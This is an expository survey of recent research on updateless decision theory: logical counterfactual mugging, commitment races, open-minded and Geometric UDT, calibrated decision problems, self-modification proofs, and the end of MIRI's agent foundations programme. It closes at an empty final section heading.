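Two identical agents of this kind that play the prisoner's dilemma with identical inputs always make the same move. "Cooperate and expect 2" is therefore accurate whenever they follow it (with 2 rescaled to fit between 0 and 1), and by the theorem on guaranteed payoffs both learn to cooperate. Neither has to prove that the other is a copy or work out what would follow if its own program returned a different output.

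With two different agents, cooperation is possible but not certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, there are agents meeting the criterion whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guarantee is 1, so the pattern may be nearly constant cooperation or nearly constant defection. Any two agents that meet the criterion each get at least 1 on average in the long run.

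In the construction behind this result, the players mostly follow the chosen pattern. Occasionally one of them tests hypotheses that predict a higher payoff, and in those rounds the other player makes the move that is worst for the tester. "Defect and expect 3" therefore yields 1 every time an agent tests it, which gives the agent grounds for rejecting it. The two agents have to coordinate on when to test, which may be unrealistic if they don't know each other. Still, Oesterheld and colleagues note that regret-minimizing learners always end up defecting.

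The agent cares only about the reward in the current round, so the criterion doesn't favour paying in counterfactual mugging, where the benefit comes in rounds in which Omega doesn't ask for money.

Extending the auction to multi-step plans is also difficult. Suppose an action leads to a fair coin toss that pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to the reward. But if another bidder can force a sale after the toss, it will offer slightly more than 10 on heads and nothing on tails. The first bidder then gets about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, so it won't bid more than the average, 7.5. The agent may then choose a worse action worth 8. If owners can refuse to sell, a bidder that happens to start out rich can keep control of the agent's future decisions and block better plans indefinitely.

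## 2023–2026: which facts should an updateless agent ignore?

A complete theory of logical counterfactuals would not be enough to define UDT. A UDT agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior, which must assign probabilities to mathematical statements as well as coin tosses. Researchers have not settled which mathematical facts the prior should already contain.

The difficulty arises when Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd, as it would after tails, and may pay $10,000 if the digit is even, as it might after heads. The digit works as a logical coin because nobody can tell whether it is odd or even without calculating it, although only one result was ever possible.

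Omega must not choose a digit it already knows to be odd, because it could then take $100 from every agent willing to pay. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) suggests that Omega ask the agent for a random number before the agent knows what the game is.

Now suppose that the digit is odd and that the agent has checked this for itself. UDT's advice depends on which prior the agent uses:

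| Prior | Probability that the digit is odd | Value of a policy of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains every mathematical truth | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |
| The agent's beliefs just before it calculated the digit | 1/2 | $4,950 | Pay |
| The agent's beliefs before it calculated anything | Almost anything | Between −$100 and $10,000 | Unclear |

Ordinary probability theory requires the prior in the top row, because a theorem is true in every consistent world and so has probability 1. An agent with this prior refuses to pay even though it has not updated on anything.

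The bottom row describes an agent that ignores all computation. It pays if its prior puts the probability of an odd digit below about 99%, but it must also use that prior for every other decision, including those that depend on whether a bridge will carry a load. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call such an agent's prior "terrible" in *Understanding Trust*. If the agent is a logical inductor, its early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then.

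The middle row gives the answer that UDT's supporters want, but that answer depends on choosing the right moment in the agent's history. The right moment is less obvious for easier facts. Few people would hand over $100 because of the first digit of pi, even though they once didn't know it was 3.

An agent is logically updateless if it ignores the results of computations as well as observations when it chooses its policy. The lack of such an agent is the second obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. In 2023 Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT in 2009, listed the problem among seven open puzzles in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was on the right track, and that as far as he knew nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven.

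Some of the puzzles would remain even if the agent had an ideal prior. In one, a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier. If 90% of the population follows UDT, the UDT agents do best by cooperating, and they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

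Another puzzle is that people care especially about themselves. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, but each copy will then care more about itself. UDT avoids this inconsistency only by assuming that the agent has no such preferences.

### Learning at the cost of a bargain

Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, concluded that the difficulty over the digit of pi is part of a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. Knowing the digit may help the agent in situations it can't foresee, and standard results on the value of information imply that learning usually helps. But an agent whose choice depends on the digit stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have existed if the digit had been different.

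Soto argues against having the agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on what the agent has learned, the facts have already influenced the choice. Otherwise, the agent is simply updateless.

The trade-off would disappear if the agent knew every situation it might face. For example, if the digit could matter only in Omega's game or as a question on a television quiz, the agent could commit to paying Omega and to calculating the digit if the quiz host asked. Real agents can't list their future situations like this, so they have to guess which facts are safe to act on.

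Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that an updateless agent might be afraid of information. In his view, such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the trade-off as deciding in advance whether a future action should depend on a future fact. An agent can always use its prior to decide this, but agents with different priors will decide differently, and Soto knew of no rule that would be right whatever the agent believed.

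This matters most when several agents face each other. In the game of chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash. But if the other driver knows this, they will go straight, and the driver who waits will have to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to going straight before learning anything about the other. Forming a guess about the other driver also counts as learning, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much, and if both do, they crash.

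Researchers call this a commitment race. One problem on Dai's list is that these races extend into "logical time", so an agent can get ahead by committing at an earlier stage of its reasoning, even if it doesn't commit earlier in physical time. Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing "to make the most uninformed decision". Both maximize expected utility according to their priors, and they crash if each assigns a high enough probability to the other giving way.

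### Updating on computations only

One reader of Soto's post proposed that the agent update on the results of all its calculations but stay updateless about what it observes. Such an agent still pays when Omega tosses a physical coin, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it doesn't rush into commitments. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post, discussed below, also argued that an agent should stick to its prior about physics and learn about logic.

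Such an agent refuses to pay when Omega uses the digit of pi. The reader accepted this loss, arguing that games with logical coins are probably rare and that the agent could sometimes commit by other means, such as building another agent that would pay. Soto doubted both points, because bargaining can have the same structure as the game with the digit, and because the agent has to commit before the calculation, when it may not have thought enough to choose the commitment well.

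The whole-number game from 2014 supports Soto's view, because updating on computations doesn't help the agent in it. The agent calculates that its human opponent will write 9, so it settles for $1.

The boundary between logical and empirical facts is also unclear. Soto cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp line separates truths of logic from truths about the world. The problem arises in early work on UDT, which used programs as worlds. A world program that takes no input has only one possible run, so a coin toss inside it is also the result of a calculation. An agent that knew the program and had time to run it would know how the coin landed without looking, and under this proposal it would refuse to pay even when the coin is physical. The proposal works as intended only while the agent is uncertain which world it lives in or can't calculate what happens there.

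### Planning for what one can foresee

Alexander Appel, who had developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, tried to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. He began a planned series of ten posts with *UDT1.01*, published under his forum name, Diffractor (2024), and promised an algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025 the series' page listed five posts.

Appel divides observations according to what the agent can prepare for. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could decide beforehand how to react to it, as one might fill in a table with a line for each possible observation. It is *unplanned* if the agent couldn't or didn't write such a table. The results of long calculations can be unplanned too, because an agent that is still working out its prior hasn't decided how to react to them.

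An agent could let a logical inductor run for a while, freeze its prices as the prior, and choose a policy for everything after that. The agent could then plan for observations of the world, but not for anything the inductor worked out before the freeze. It would pay Omega if it calculated the digit of pi after the freeze, but refuse if the inductor had already settled the digit.

This resembles Demski's 2017 policy selection, and it also leaves open the choice of when to stop. The agent can't avoid that choice by planning for the result of every calculation, because a table covering 100 yes-or-no calculations needs 2^100 lines.

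The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, sets out the case for waiting. An agent that decides later can respond to events that nobody foresaw when an early plan would have been made. Under certain assumptions, a logical inductor's prices come to favour thinking longer before deciding. Appel remarks that all the interesting philosophy is hidden in those assumptions. Soto, who knew of Appel's unpublished results, reported that updateless policies need not be very hard to compute and can do well in the long run, provided there isn't too much information that the agent would be harmed by learning. Games with logical coins involve such information, so the condition excludes worlds with too many of them.

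### Possibilities the agent never thought of

An agent's prior may also leave out something important because the agent has never thought of it. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin worried that an early advanced AI system might commit too hastily for this reason. Under their proposal, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best by that revised prior, among the policies that fit what it has already done. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent revises its prior without conditioning on what it has seen.

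They illustrate this with a game of chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice responds. A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and goes straight only if she would then swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, so she expects a normal predictor to swerve.

Alice then sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight regardless. Suppose she decides she should have given this probability *c* from the start. Always going straight is then worth −10*c*, because she crashes only into crazy predictors. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight is worth −1. So she swerves if *c* is above 1/10, and avoids a crash if the predictor is crazy.

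However, a normal predictor can foresee this too. It goes straight in order to put the idea of crazy predictors into Alice's head, and she swerves. She gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had never had the idea. Macé and his colleagues show that in some decision problems, no agent can be both immune to this trick and optimal by the revised prior, though they don't prove that every agent like Alice loses.

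Macé and colleagues describe a second kind of agent that goes back to its old policy whenever revising it would let others exploit it. Such an agent can't be tricked this way, but it crashes into crazy predictors. If *c* is 1/2, sticking to the old policy is worth −5 under the revised prior, and swerving is worth −1. They prefer the agent that swerves. They leave open how to set the revised prior, and they don't extend the proposal to uncertainty about mathematics.

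### Paying Omega every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gave the name a wider meaning. Demski was concerned that a UDT agent may never learn, even if it has thought of every possibility. He imagines that Omega repeats the mugging every week forever, always using the result of the same coin toss, so that on heads it would have paid out every week. If paying is right in the first week, the same calculation makes it right in every later week, so a UDT agent never stops paying. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi.

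In his other example, Lizard World, lizards reward agents whose policy on Earth is to act like someone who updates, much as No-mega pays agents who would refuse Omega. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1%, and the lizards pay $1,000,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. A policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The UDT agent therefore refuses Omega, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth.

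Demski concludes that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging only if we assume that nothing else in the prior interferes. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, and a broad prior contains many worlds that could interfere.

He considers a condition called Eventual Learning. At each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have after updating only on its observations up to an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f* grows without limit. If *f* lags a year behind, the agent ignores the past year's observations when it chooses a policy but uses everything older. It pays Omega whenever Omega uses a fresh coin, but stops paying for the old coin after about a year. It also eventually stops believing in Lizard World.

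By the agent's original prior, stopping loses an average of $4,950 a week. Demski imagines a critic who raises this objection, arguing that UDT departs from the best play in its own branch only when it has good reason to, and that an agent that updates will wish it could rewrite itself not to update. Demski answers that a reason that looks good by the prior is good only if the prior is good. He doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show that updatelessness and learning can conflict.

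Demski's positive argument concerns a machine that already knows what people value and needs only a prior. The critic wants to give it the human prior. But if we had narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the machine could find out which was right, we would want it to find out and act on the right one. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

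This use of the name differs from the original. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three researchers behind the 2023 proposal explained that they had meant changes to the prior that come from thinking of new possibilities or from reflecting on how to choose priors. A coin toss that the agent has always known about involves neither. The forum's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, has a definition broad enough to cover both uses, in which an agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

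### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

Demski also replied to his critic that nobody had proved that even a UDT agent would avoid modifying its own code. In March 2025 he, Hsia and Rapoport offered such proofs for two versions of UDT, but presented them as preliminary sketches.

For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the result requires the agent to expect the same utility from any two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour once all self-modifications have taken effect. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has the same expected utility as one that prescribes the resulting behaviour directly, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

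Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. UDT 1.0, which chooses the action for each observation separately, is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in Dai's game with two copies. A simple theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues call this assumption unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions.

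Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower conditions. Self-modification may change the response to only one other observation, and can't force further modifications. Rewriting a response must be worth the same as already having that response. The agent must know that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will do. It must also expect that its best response to one observation, chosen separately, fits with the best combination of responses. Finally, it must expect to do at least as well by following the best combination, whatever that turns out to be, as it would if it knew the actions. Demski and colleagues compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

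These theorems concern whether an agent is stable as judged by its own prior. An agent that refuses Omega because of the lizards can meet that standard as easily as one with a sensible prior, so we can't use the theorems to choose a prior. They also don't yet cover agents that are uncertain about mathematics.

To extend them, Demski and colleagues start from a case in which an updateless agent properly takes evidence into account. Omega uses a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. It asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid. The right policy depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

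- If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses, the agent should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row it is 11/12, so the agent should refuse.
- If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw.

UDT 1.1 gives both answers from a single prior. In the first case it acts as if it had updated, because Omega takes the evidence into account when making its prediction. Demski and colleagues hope that an agent could treat its own calculations the same way, acting on them unless something outside the branch gives it a reason not to. The agent could then build sound bridges even if it started with a terrible prior.

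Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to define such an agent. One obstacle is deciding what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's entire list of beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible list. But a sentence describing all of a logical inductor's prices is much longer than any sentence it has priced so far, so the inductor can't give it a probability. Sam Eisenstat designed a modified inductor that can reason about such long sentences and whose price changes count as ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that UDT 1.0 could run on such an inductor if a few more conditions held, such as the agent's expectations for two quantities adding up to its expectation for their sum. An earlier attempt by Demski and Soto in 2023 produced a version of UDT, but *Understanding Trust* describes it as not a very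 good one.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's 2024 post also suggested that the possible worlds in an agent's prior could bargain with one another. In his example Omega comes only five times, always using the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. He supposes that the heads and tails branches settle on the number of payments that gives the highest product of their final wealth:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
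|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Ordinary UDT, which adds the two branches instead of multiplying them, would pay all five times and leave the tails branch with nothing.

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, turned this idea into a rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses. It works out the policy π₀ that an ordinary updating agent would follow, which serves as the fallback if the hypotheses can't agree. It then picks the policy π with the highest value of

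(EU₁(π) − EU₁(π₀)) × (EU₂(π) − EU₂(π₀)) × …

where EU₁ is the expected utility according to the first hypothesis, and so on. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. Each hypothesis should end up with at least what it would get from an agent that updates. The result is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one hypothesis without being worse for another.

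Demski's motivating example is a machine that has to find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, and considers the two equally likely. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people care only about their own universe, the best policy is to find out what they value and make that, which is worth 95 on average. UDT chooses this policy, as anyone would want.

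But suppose people also care, just as much, about what the machine would have made if their values had been different. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they don't, an average of 100. Finding out what they value and making it is still worth 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after seeing that people want puppies.

Geometric UDT won't do this, because the puppy hypothesis would get 0 instead of the 90 that the fallback gives it. One reader thought the machine should still make rainbows, since on these assumptions they are the more efficient way to satisfy people who don't care which universe they are in. Demski answered that this would be right if people actually valued an even mixture. If they value one of the two and don't know which, he wants a policy that serves their true values well, whichever those are.

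The rule protects the puppy hypothesis less than it seems to. If the machine made puppies for people who want rainbows and rainbows for people who want puppies, each hypothesis would still get its 100 or 90, but entirely from the other universe. The product is zero for both this policy and the sensible one, so the rule doesn't favor either.

In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent pays depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback gives each $0, and a policy of paying gives heads a gain of $10,000 and tails a loss of $100. The product is negative, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis contains both results of the toss, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. In the symmetric version, both sides gain $9,900 by paying, so the agent pays under either division. With the digit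 of pi, the agent again refuses if "odd" and "even" are in separate hypotheses and pays if they are in the same one. One therefore still has to decide which facts the agent should ignore, now by choosing where to divide the prior.

The rule also has trouble when one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues. No policy can benefit both, so the product is never above zero, and the agent has no preference between the fallback and a policy that would be better for every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has such an opposite, no improvement is acceptable to all of them. Demski expects this to be common when the hypotheses come from machine learning.

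A commenter also found a slip in the formula. If a policy makes two hypotheses worse off by 10 each, the product of their losses is +100, which is higher than the 25 from a policy that makes both better off by 5. The formula should therefore consider only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off. For the opposites, Demski suggests requiring only that the policy be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values. Someone would then have to choose the coalition as well as the division.

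## 2018–2026: disagreement over what a solution must do

Researchers disagree about what a decision theory should do and which decision problems it can be excused for failing. For example, Geometric UDT can refuse to pay Omega, and whether that counts against it depends on what one wants from a decision theory. MIRI, which posed the problems in 2014, no longer has the team that worked on them.

### Advice or design

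Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, describes three things people may want from decision theory. Some want good advice for an agent with given beliefs and options. Others want to design a procedure that chooses well in many situations. Others want to understand agency as it occurs in the world, in animals as well as people and machines.

If the aim is to give advice, a problem consists of the agent's beliefs and preferences at one moment, plus its available actions. Demski calls this a decision-point and thinks it leaves out too much. He defines a decision *procedure* as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action, and a decision *problem* as a function that takes a procedure and returns an outcome and its utility. The problem can run the procedure on one or more decision-points but has no access to its code.

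The difference matters in Transparent Newcomb, the version with two transparent boxes, here with a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. An adviser who starts from that moment will say to take both, as CDT and EDT do. A designer runs each procedure through the whole problem:

| What the procedure does on seeing a full large box | What Omega does | Result |
|---|---|---|
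| Takes both boxes | Leaves the large box empty | $1,000 |
| Leaves the small box | Fills the large box | $1,000,000 |

The designer needs no logical counterfactual, because comparing two different programs involves no contradiction. But this works only because the problem's author has already marked every place where the world depends on the procedure. If an opponent agrees with the agent 80% of the time, somebody still has to decide how the opponent's move changes when the agent's procedure is replaced. So Demski's definition helps people score decision theories, but an agent inside the world can't use it until it has found those places itself.

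### Problems that an agent can't be in

Demski uses his definition to ask whether a given procedure can face a given problem at all. His main example is the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to EDT. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent prefers to smoke, whether or not it gets cancer. CDT recommends smoking, but on most accounts EDT recommends against it, because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

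Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of those people smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 80% of people with the lesion get cancer and 10% of people without it do, then 73% of smokers get cancer, compared with 17% of non-smokers. These figures don't apply to a CDT agent, which smokes whether or not it has the lesion, or to an agent that always abstains. Both have the population's average risk of 45%.

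Demski set the puzzle aside for years because of this inconsistency. But Transparent Newcomb, which he thought was perfectly well defined, seems to have the same defect, since a CDT agent will never see the large box full. He proposes two definitions of a "calibrated" problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs match what actually happens.

**Observation calibration** assumes that the problem always consults the procedure with some observation. The beliefs the problem supplies must match the true probabilities given that observation, unless the observation has probability zero. Transparent Newcomb with a CDT agent passes because the agent never actually sees a full large box, so Omega is free to ask about one. The Smoking Lesion fails because it supplies a probability of 73% when the true one is 45%.

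Because it demands accurate beliefs, this definition brings back EDT's division by zero. Demski considers three repairs:

- EDT could refuse to take any action with probability zero. But then whoever writes the problem can force any choice by giving all the other actions probability zero, which he regards as a real defect.
- The agent could have a "trembling hand" that takes every action with some tiny probability. He likes this option because it resembles learning from experience.
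- The definition could require accurate beliefs about everything except the agent's own actions.

The trembling hand is equivalent to exploration. It makes the probabilities well defined, but in work from 2017, exploring agents lost the bonus in Newcomb's problem because the predictor didn't foresee when they would explore. Exempting actions from the definition doesn't settle where the agent's beliefs about untaken actions should come from.

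**Subjective-state calibration** is stricter about what Omega may imagine. Any set of beliefs given to the decision procedure must be accurate across all the occasions on which the procedure receives it, including those Omega imagines. The usual version of Transparent Newcomb fails this condition because Omega consults an agent that believes the box is full when it may not be. Demski repairs the problem by letting the agent believe only that the box *appears* full, so the agent knows that it may itself be imaginary.

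After this repair, even a causal agent can have a reason to leave the small box, just as it might pay Omega in counterfactual mugging if it suspected that it was a simulation. If it gives equal weight to one imagined occasion and one real one, leaving the small box has a 50% chance of causing $1,000,000 to appear for its real counterpart and a 50% chance of costing it $1,000.

Demski dislikes that this definition requires a view on anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among many observers. If Omega imagined the scene nine more times for no reason, the same counting would lower the agent's probability of being real from 1/2 to 1/11. Observation calibration doesn't depend on how many times Omega imagines the scene.

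Demski also thinks observation calibration, the looser definition, is more general. By enlarging the space of possibilities, one can reinterpret nearly any problem that meets the stricter definition as one that meets the looser one, while the reverse seems to require weaker predictors. If we accept the looser definition for this reason and judge procedures by their average utility, the best policy is by definition the one UDT picks. But he says he could come to believe that the two definitions are equally general, which would remove this argument for UDT.

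### Optimal, given a prior

Demski admits that UDT has a limitation even under the definition that favours it. For any observation-calibrated problem, some UDT procedure does as well as possible, but no single procedure does so for all of them, because a decision-point contains the agent's present beliefs and not the prior it started with.

For example, suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging knows the coin landed tails and has no record of how likely heads was beforehand. If heads had a probability of 1/2, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average. If heads had a probability of 1/1,000, it loses $89.90 on average. The agent's beliefs at the moment of choice can be identical in both cases, so the procedure must assume a prior, and that prior will be wrong in one of them.

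CDT and EDT need no prior at the moment of choice, although CDT needs information about causes. Demski doesn't think needing a prior is a serious drawback if an agent has one anyway, as in AIXI, an idealized learning agent with a prior over computable environments. The drawback is more serious for agents whose basic concepts change as they learn. One could add the prior to the decision-point, which Demski sees as a form of open-minded updatelessness, but someone would still have to specify which mathematical truths the prior contains.

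Calibration also affects how to evaluate an agent. An agent that would refuse a perfectly informed blackmailer never receives the threat, so a problem that begins with the threat is miscalibrated for that agent. Demski usually counts this in the agent's favour, because he thinks we shouldn't criticize a design for what it does in situations it will never be in. He expects exceptions but has no rule for identifying them.

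This argument is a more careful version of his 2019 reply to MacAskill's bomb case, which was that the story starts too late. People who want advice have little reason to accept the argument. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, considered the claim that an agent who notices its own urge to smoke already has the bad news, so smoking tells it nothing more. He granted that a fully rational agent therefore never faces a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also tell partly rational agents what to do, including those that don't know themselves well. Demski replies that designers don't put flaws into their designs on purpose, and that even an agent with poor introspection can learn how it tends to behave.

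### Acts and policies

Some people think the two sides are answering different questions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything, including what sort of person to be. It can then be right to defect against one's twin and also right to be someone who cooperates. Demski reports that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann takes a similar view in conversation. The researcher Cole Wyeth wants separate fields called action theory, policy theory and agent theory.

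On this view, CDT or EDT could be correct about acts and UDT correct about policies, and Newcomb's problem would give no reason to choose between them. Demski objects that an agent isn't a string of unrelated acts. An agent's parts generally serve shared purposes, which is why a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks good advice shouldn't make an agent's decisions work against one another.

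He suggests testing for such conflict by asking whether some other procedure would be better for one decision-point and no worse for the rest. In the symmetric version of counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses fails the test, because it would be better off on both sides of the coin if it paid on both. In Nesov's original version, paying costs the agent $100 on tails. If the agent's preferences on each side concern only the money it has on that side, no change helps one side without hurting the other, and refusing passes the test.

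Demski prefers a version based on the idea behind Geometric UDT, which treats some facts about the world as part of what the agent is unsure it cares about. An agent that counts the coin's result among those facts may refuse to pay Omega. An agent that counts every fact updates on everything, and one that counts none is fully updateless. He says the idea isn't fully worked out. So far, his argument rules out some incoherent agents but doesn't show that an agent must pay in the case UDT's supporters have used since 2009.

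Logical counterfactuals would still be needed if the theory of acts and the theory of policies were separate fields. The first needs an account of what would follow from an act that a program provably won't take, and the second needs an account of which other processes in the world would change if the program had a different policy.

### Which problems count

Anyone who judges decision theories by their results has to exclude some problems from the comparison. Critics of FDT have imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in it. Its believers would do badly, but a government could do the same to believers in any theory, so defenders of FDT call the case unfair. Critics answer that if bad results don't always show that an agent is irrational, then the smaller winnings of agents who follow causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem don't show that they are irrational either.

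Both sides need a rule about what a payoff may depend on. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* draws the line differently for different theories. For an updateless theory, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input. For a theory that updates, such as timeless decision theory, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually receives. Adding the causal theorist whom Schwarz had in mind gives three possible lines:

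| The payoff may depend on | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | Law against FDT believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the act itself causes | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| What the agent does on inputs it receives | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| What the agent would do on any input | Fair | Fair | Unfair |

Supporters of each theory can therefore dismiss the cases where it does badly as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to win in all fair problems, but someone who separates fair from unfair problems as in the top row can accept their calculations and deny that the problems are fair.

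Even the most permissive line doesn't separate the cases cleanly, because one can often turn a punishment for reasoning into a punishment for behaviour. Suppose that instead of asking what people believe, Omega works out what each agent would do in Newcomb's problem, and pays $1,000,000 to those who would take both boxes. The payoff depends only on what the agent would do on some input. An agent that expects to face exactly one of these two Omegas, both perfect predictors, should take one box only if it has more than about a 50.03% chance of facing Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case, because they count only behaviour in the problem at hand. An updateless theorist can't exclude it so easily, since counterfactual mugging also rewards agents for what they would do in a situation they aren't in.

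The same uncertainty affects Troll Bridge. A rule that considers only behaviour would exclude the probabilistic version, in which the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing. It would admit the proof-based version, which some people still consider unfair, and the "evil" problems for modal agents.

### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI's priorities changed several times while these arguments continued. According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI 2024), it began to focus in 2013 on "agent foundations", its name for theoretical work that includes decision theory. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a different programme that involved more engineering, and kept most of that work private.

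In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares described that newer programme as having "largely failed". It had aimed at new foundations for AI that wouldn't rely on gradient descent, the method developers use to train current machine-learning systems. Soares wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. His verdict didn't concern logical counterfactuals or UDT. In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive instead of assuming it. That boundary was one of the difficulties Demski and Garrabrant had described in 2018.

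MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. By January 2024 its leaders considered it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and they put policy and communications ahead of research. One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory useful to regulators.

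In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's sponsorship, before deciding to part ways. Below the newsletter, a commenter speaking for MIRI said that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to support it themselves, but that he was still glad it existed.

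MIRI didn't give lack of money as a reason. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and said it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because it had scaled back its research.

### Why the work stalled, according to those who did it

Soares and Yudkowsky said they ended their support because they thought the work would not be finished before someone built smarter-than-human AI. That reason leaves open whether the problems have a solution.

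Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it considerably, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also said that the process that ended in the team's removal, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. His complaint was about secret research in general. Much of the work on logical counterfactuals was public, so secrecy can explain only part of the slow progress there.

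Dai gave a different reason for the lack of outside help. He suggested in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that MIRI had been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had told them this line of thought made decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realized. Schwarz had already published his referee's report partly to explain why academics resisted FDT. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

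None of them says the problems proved impossible or gives a full technical explanation of why the attempts failed. The dates suggest that lack of effort only partly explains the failure. Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that his agents needed the chicken rule, Garrabrant had found the faults in exploration by 2017, and Demski published Troll Bridge in 2019, all while MIRI's theorists were still working on the subject.

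Some researchers probably also moved on because they thought they had an adequate answer, as Demski and Kosoy largely did by 2021. Someone who wanted to know what would have happened if a particular program had taken a different action had no reason to be satisfied with Demski's learned expectations or Kosoy's worst-case guarantees.

### Who is still working on it

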